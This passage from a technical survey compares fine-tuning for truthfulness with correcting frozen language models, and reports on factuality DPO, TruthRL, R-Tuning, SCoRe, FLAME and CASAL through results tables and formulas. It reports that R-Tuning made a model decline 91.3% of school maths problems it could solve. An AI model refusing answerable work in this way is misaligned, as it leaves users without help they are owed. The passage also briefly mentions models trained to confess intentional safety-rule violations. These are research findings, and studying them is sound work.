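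Comparisons should also give each method the same number of calls and the same amount of time. In Sun's tests, criticising and revising an answer scored 73.5% with two calls, rewriting it without criticism scored the same, and reasoning before answering scored 73.0% with one call. Kamoi and colleagues found this problem of weak first prompts in studies of revision. ROSE also takes as long as two ordinary answers, so it should be compared with the best the unmodified model can do in that time.

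Tuning data can distort a comparison even when the model stays frozen. Sun's add-on gained 7.5 points when its training data overlapped with TruthfulQA, but only 1 point when the data came from another dataset. A separate experiment with the same overlap showed a loss of 1.5 points, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Fazli and colleagues describe AFTER as perhaps the only exception to their pattern, because on one image benchmark it reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations and increased its coverage of real objects. But AFTER includes a small network trained on the same benchmark, which may explain the exception.

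*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a sounder procedure for choosing the steering strength. It limits how much ability the model may lose, finds the strength that changes the target behaviour most within that limit, and then tests that strength, unchanged, on new questions. The limit protects only the abilities measured, so these should include free writing as well as multiple-choice exams. Otherwise the procedure could accept an edit like the one that ruined the 70B model's conversation.

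## How this compares with fine-tuning for truthfulness

Fine-tuning changes the weights, which the methods described so far leave fixed. A developer trains an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples than it was first trained on. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one labelled better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards or penalises them. None of these techniques makes a model more truthful by itself, because what the model learns depends on which answers the developer rewards.

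### Preference training on true and false claims

To reward true answers, someone first has to find out which answers are true. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, automated this step, because professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes for a single biography. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, such as ten short biographies of one person.
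2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into claims.
3. The system scores every claim. One version checks it against Wikipedia. Another turns it into a question, has Llama 1 answer 20 times, and uses the share of answers that fall in the most common group.
4. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the system labels the one with the higher average score as better.
5. The developer trains the model on these pairs.

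The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log (π(*y*₊) ÷ π₀(*y*₊)) − log (π(*y*₋) ÷ π₀(*y*₋))])

Here *y*₊ is the better answer and *y*₋ the worse one, π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under the original model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

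Tian and colleagues also tested two methods for frozen models, DoLa and Inference-Time Intervention. The table gives the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Every method started from a version of the model already trained to write answers in the right form. The probes for Inference-Time Intervention used labels from the same Wikipedia checker.

| Method | Right claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Share right, biographies | Share right, medical answers |
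|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| DoLa | 13.4 | 5.8 | 69.6% | 69.0% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 18.5 | 5.8 | 76.0% | 73.0% |
| Preference training, scored by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 70.4% |
| Preference training, scored by Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 78.3% |

Training with Wikipedia scores gave the highest share of correct claims on both tasks. Training with confidence scores was less effective, and on medical questions it did worse than Inference-Time Intervention. It also rewards any misconception that Llama 1 repeats in all 20 answers.

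The same Wikipedia checker chose the training pairs and graded the results, which could favour the trained model. But human raters also found a large improvement, judging 58.2% of the claims in Llama 1's biographies correct before training and 84.6% afterwards. They did not rate the answers from DoLa or Inference-Time Intervention.

The two approaches can also work together. When Tian and colleagues applied DoLa to models they had trained with Wikipedia scores, the share of correct claims increased in three of four tests. In Llama 1's biographies, the share rose from 81.2% to 86.4%, although the number of correct claims per biography fell from 14.8 to 12.4.

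Some preference training needs no outside check of the model's answers. *GRATH* (Chen, Song and Li, 2024) had a model write one correct and one incorrect answer to each of about 1,100 science questions, then trained it to prefer the answer it had called correct. Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy on TruthfulQA's single-answer test (MC1) rose from 30.2% to 54.7%, while its scores on two tests of general ability fell slightly.

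This gain is hard to interpret because the model had no new source of factual information to learn from. Training on human-annotated answers to the same kind of science questions raised the score by only 6.5 points and lowered the score of another model, Zephyr, by 4.2. If label accuracy explained the gain, the annotated answers should have worked at least as well. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the training answers resemble those in the test. The prompt that produced the training answers included six examples from TruthfulQA, so the model may have partly learned what a correct answer in that test looks like.

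A pair of long answers also gives a rather crude signal, because training makes any false sentences in the preferred answer more likely and any true sentences in the rejected answer less likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) checks each sentence and lets the model learn only from the correct facts in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer.

### Training a model to decline

A developer can also train a model to say when it doesn't know. In one version of R-Tuning, the developer samples 256 answers to each training question and, if none is right, replaces the reference answer with "I don't know". The model is then trained to imitate the resulting set of answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with its own reinforcement learning method.

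TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the training compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, five wrong ones and one that declines. The average reward is (2 − 5) ÷ 8, or −0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.86. Declining has an advantage of 0.375 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.44, so the model becomes more likely to decline. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the advantage of declining would be −0.44. Training therefore makes declining more likely when the model's attempts at a question are more often wrong than right, which is the same 50% threshold that the Omniscience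 Index implies.

If the model also lost a point for declining, every response in a group of only wrong answers and refusals would get the same reward, so training on that group would not favor declining. Wei and colleagues tested this version, and it almost eliminated declining.

The developer can move the threshold by changing the reward for declining, *d*. If a model is right with probability *q*, its expected reward for answering is *q* − (1 − *q*), which exceeds *d* when *q* is above (1 + *d*) ÷ 2. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B responded to three values of *d* on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

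| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and only about one right answer. Moving from 0 to 0.5 removed another 3.6 wrong answers but also about six right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does considerably more harm than a right answer does good.

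The reward can also depend on stated confidence. Wei and colleagues cite two papers from 2026, *Rewarding Doubt* and *Beyond Binary Rewards*, that train models in this way to express or reason about their uncertainty. A natural choice of penalty is the Brier score. If a model is right with probability *q* and states a confidence of *p*, its expected penalty is:

*q* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*) × *p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q* × (1 − *q*)

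The expected penalty is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% confidence and 0.30 if it states 100%. But a model could avoid the penalty by giving answers certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, so the developer has to reward correct answers as well.

### Training a model to revise

An operator who asks a frozen model to revise has to accept whatever recovery rate and harm rate the model happens to have. Training can change both. SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a model attempt each problem twice and uses reinforcement learning to improve the second attempt. If the reward depended only on the final answer, the model could learn to answer as well as possible the first time and then repeat itself. SCoRe therefore starts with a stage that keeps the first attempts close to those of the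 original model while it rewards better second attempts. A later stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus proportional to the difference between their scores:

bonus = α × (score of second attempt − score of first attempt)

The bonus is positive when the model corrects a wrong answer and negative when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues used mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check each attempt. Factual answers are harder to check automatically, so a developer who wanted to train a model to revise its answers for truthfulness would need reference answers or a checker like Tian and colleagues'.

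### What training can spoil

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that training a model on facts it lacks can make it worse at recalling the facts it already knew.

The researchers tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on questions about people, places and works. They classed a fact as unknown if the model got it wrong in all 170 attempts, and the others as known to varying degrees. They then trained the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the trained models on other facts. The table compares stopping training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, with continuing for 50 passes, by which time the model had learned every training example.

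| Training facts | All test facts, stopped early | All test facts, after 50 passes | Well-known test facts, stopped early | Well-known test facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sometimes right before | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The "well-known" facts are those that the original model got right with every prompt when it always picked the most probable token. After full training on unknown facts, it got almost half of the well-known facts wrong, even though nothing in the training set contradicted them. This likely happened because the model learned to give answers that its existing knowledge didn't support.

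The model also learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point it had learned most of the known training facts but few of the unknown ones, so the unknown facts had done little harm. In a regression across the training runs, learning a full set of known facts added about 7 points to test accuracy, and learning a full set of unknown facts took away about 8. Stopping early or removing unknown facts from the training set avoids most of the damage but gives up most of the new knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning probably does less harm, because the test didn't let the model decline to answer and 50 passes over the training data is extreme.

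Training a model to be helpful can have a similar effect. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B in the two usual steps, first to imitate human-written answers and then with preference training for following instructions. Before this training, when the model was given five example biographies in its prompt, 53.1% of the claims in the biographies it wrote were correct. Afterwards, 42.3% were correct. The number of correct claims per biography rose from 15.3 to 24.6, but the number of wrong claims rose from 13.5 to 35.0.

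FLAME treats requests for facts separately. For these, the model is trained to imitate answers it wrote itself, so that it isn't trained on facts it hadn't already learned. The preference training also adds pairs of answers that an automatic checker has ranked by accuracy. The resulting model wrote 25.9 correct claims and 28.5 incorrect ones per biography. On general instructions, a judge preferred its answers to those of the conventionally trained model 51.2% of the time, so the gain in accuracy did not make it less helpful. Training for accuracy alone did make the model less helpful, and the judge preferred its answers only 40.8% of the time.

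Studies of models' internals suggest that training leaves much of a model's stored knowledge where it was. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B before and after they were trained to be assistants. They ran each model on a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a true statement about Paris. If the replacement pushed the model towards answering "true", they inferred that the activation carried the relevant knowledge. The resulting maps of where Llama stores this knowledge were almost identical before and after training, with correlations of 0.98 or more.

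The direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones also changed little, and a direction found before training could still steer the model afterwards. The direction for refusing harmful requests changed considerably. Du and colleagues could not explain changes in confidence by the neurons that earlier work had linked to confidence. Their maps set weaker effects to zero, which may hide smaller changes, and the statements were very simple. But if the results hold more widely, an operator may be able to prepare a truthfulness vector once and keep using it after some kinds of further training.

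### Training and retrieval on the same model

Lin and colleagues also compared retrieval directly with training in a smaller experiment, which tested Llama 2 7B on writing biographies of 183 people. They gave the model retrieved passages about each person, and separately trained it in several ways.

| What the researchers did | Share of claims right | Right claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
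| Nothing beyond example biographies | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Put retrieved passages in the prompt | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Preference training on the model's own texts, ranked by accuracy | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Imitation of texts written with retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference training that favoured texts written with retrieval | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Retrieval gained 16.3 points and the best training gained 2.5. The last two rows cover attempts to train the benefit of retrieval into the weights. The texts written with retrieval were more accurate, but a model trained to write like them without the passages made more errors than before. It had apparently learned to give the same level of detail without learning the facts needed to get the details right. These figures aren't comparable with Tian and colleagues' much larger gains, because the two studies used different people,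 starting models and procedures.

Wei and colleagues tested retrieval and TruthRL separately and together on two small models. They trained on questions from CRAG and tested on CRAG and three other datasets. The table shows averages across all four datasets.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, neither | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
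| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, neither | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, retrieval | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, both | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

Retrieval gave Llama more right answers but did not reduce its wrong ones, because the model also declined to answer less often when it had documents. Training more than halved its wrong answers but did not increase its right ones. Combining the two gave Llama more right answers and fewer wrong ones than either alone. Qwen gained more from retrieval, and adding training then removed 32 wrong answers and one right answer per 100 questions.

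Without retrieval, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same questions raised Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 75.2% and lowered its right answers from 32.1% to 24.8%. In Wei and colleagues' table, it raised accuracy only with retrieval, although they describe this kind of training as raising accuracy. They also found that taking a majority vote over more answers from the untrained model reduced errors, and that training for accuracy alone removed much of this benefit.

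### What each approach can change

In their survey of honesty, Li and colleagues distinguish self-knowledge (a model recognises what it knows) from self-expression (it states its knowledge faithfully). The table uses this distinction to compare the two approaches.

| Question | Correcting a frozen model | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Can it add facts? | Yes, but only from outside evidence | Yes, slowly and at some risk to other facts |
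| Can it improve the expression of known facts? | Sometimes, with better prompts or more reasoning | Yes, in tests on small models |
| Can it improve self-knowledge? | It can make use of existing signals | It can train the model to act on them, and may improve them |
| Does it carry over to new subjects? | Search does, if the sources cover them | It depends heavily on the method |
| Can an operator undo it? | Yes, by removing the added step | Yes, by restoring the earlier weights |
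| Does it work on closed models? | Yes, if it needs only text | Only if the provider allows it |

The row on self-knowledge is the most disputed. Wei and colleagues conclude that TruthRL makes a model better at recognizing the limits of its knowledge. Their Llama model declined to answer 84.5% of the questions that almost no method could answer. Yona and colleagues doubt that models can tell their true answers from their false ones well enough to avoid withholding many true ones.

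A rough calculation shows that both could be right. Without retrieval, the Llama model trained with the version of TruthRL that penalised declining answered every question, getting 36.7% right and 63.3% wrong. The normal version got 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong, so in effect it withheld about 16% of the first model's right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A filter on the first model could withhold similar shares if its confidence signal had an AUROC of around 0.8, and semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests on other models. The training may therefore have taught the model to use a signal of doubt it already had. The main comparison did not include a frozen model with a calibrated filter, which would have tested this.

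Whether training carries over to new subjects depends on what the model learned. Wei and colleagues trained Llama models on factual questions, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before this training, the model got 83.0% of the problems right. After R-Tuning, it got 2.4% right and declined to answer 91.3%. After TruthRL, it got 84.6% right. One possible reason is that R-Tuning has the model copy "I don't know" from fixed labels, while TruthRL penalises it for declining questions it usually gets right.

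LoRA, which Chen and colleagues used for GRATH, makes training easier to undo. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights that an operator can load or remove.

### When training becomes cheaper

Ignoring any difference in quality, training becomes cheaper than correction after this many queries:

break-even = cost of training ÷ extra cost of correction per query

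Suppose training costs $50,000 and correction adds $0.002 to each query (both figures are invented). Training then pays for itself after 25 million queries. If the model stays available for sixteen months, as GPT-5 does in OpenAI's API, the operator needs about 51,000 queries a day to break even. The operator would have to pay for training again after switching to a new model.

Training often replaces only part of the correction. If 30% of queries still need the extra step after training, for instance because they concern facts that change, training saves $0.0014 per query and the break-even point rises to about 36 million queries.

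The number of false answers can matter far more than either cost. Let *L* be the cost of a false answer, and let the error rates be *e*ₜ with training and *e*_c with correction. The break-even point then becomes:

cost of training ÷ (extra cost of correction − *L* × (*e*ₜ − *e*_c))

If a false answer costs $1 and the trained model makes 0.2 percentage points more errors than the corrected one, the extra errors cost $0.002 per query. That cancels the entire saving, so training never pays for itself. If the trained model makes 0.2 points fewer errors, the break-even point falls to 12.5 million queries. An operator should therefore measure the difference in errors on its own questions before comparing prices. Detecting a 0.2-point difference takes many thousands of questions, so for many operators the break-even point will remain a rough estimate.

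### Where the line blurs

Some methods train a model to produce by itself the effect of an outside intervention. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) starts with ordinary steering. It sorts questions into those the model can answer and those it cannot, and averages each group's activations at the end of the question. The difference between the averages gives one vector that pushes the model towards declining and another that pushes it towards answering. The method adds the appropriate vector to each question's activations, then trains the weights so that the model produces the resulting activations without steering.

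Once trained, a CASAL model needs no extra software or computation, but the operator cannot switch the steering off or adjust its strength for a single query. CASAL uses different targets for known and unknown questions, unlike the fixed edit that Li and colleagues wrote into Llama 2's bias terms after their work on Inference-Time Intervention.

Other researchers train models to report on themselves. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to predict whether its answer would change if they removed part of the prompt, such as a hint at the answer. They created the training labels by running the original model with and without the hint. Training also changed the model's behaviour, so some of the labels became out of date.

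Although the labels recorded the model's old behaviour, the trained model described its new behaviour better. In the test with hints, its explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of the cases where the two differed. The model described its new behaviour better only when the training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original behaviour. Changes to the activations that affected the model's answer tended to affect its explanation in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89), which suggests that the answer and explanation share some internal processing.

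That is better evidence of a link between reports and inner states than most experiments on untrained models provide, but it concerns hints, flattery and refusals. A model might accurately report that a hint changed its answer without being able to tell which answer is true. Yona and colleagues cite an example from a 2025 study, in which Joglekar and colleagues trained models to "confess". The training worked for intentional violations of safety rules but did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues argue that a model cannot learn to report an error that its internal states do not represent.

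Reasoning models make the distinction between fine-tuning and frozen-model methods less clear. An operator who lets one think for longer changes no weights, but developers trained the model to reason at length, and any tendency to check its work probably comes partly from that training. The same training can also encourage guessing because, as Wei and colleagues note, it usually rewards only correct answers. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which thinking increased hallucinations or made models less likely to decline when they should, whereas Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered many facts that models could not recall directly. These findings are compatible, since a model that thinks for longer may both retrieve more facts and guess more often. An operator can compare the two effects by running the same questions with thinking on and off and counting right, wrong and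 declined answers separately.
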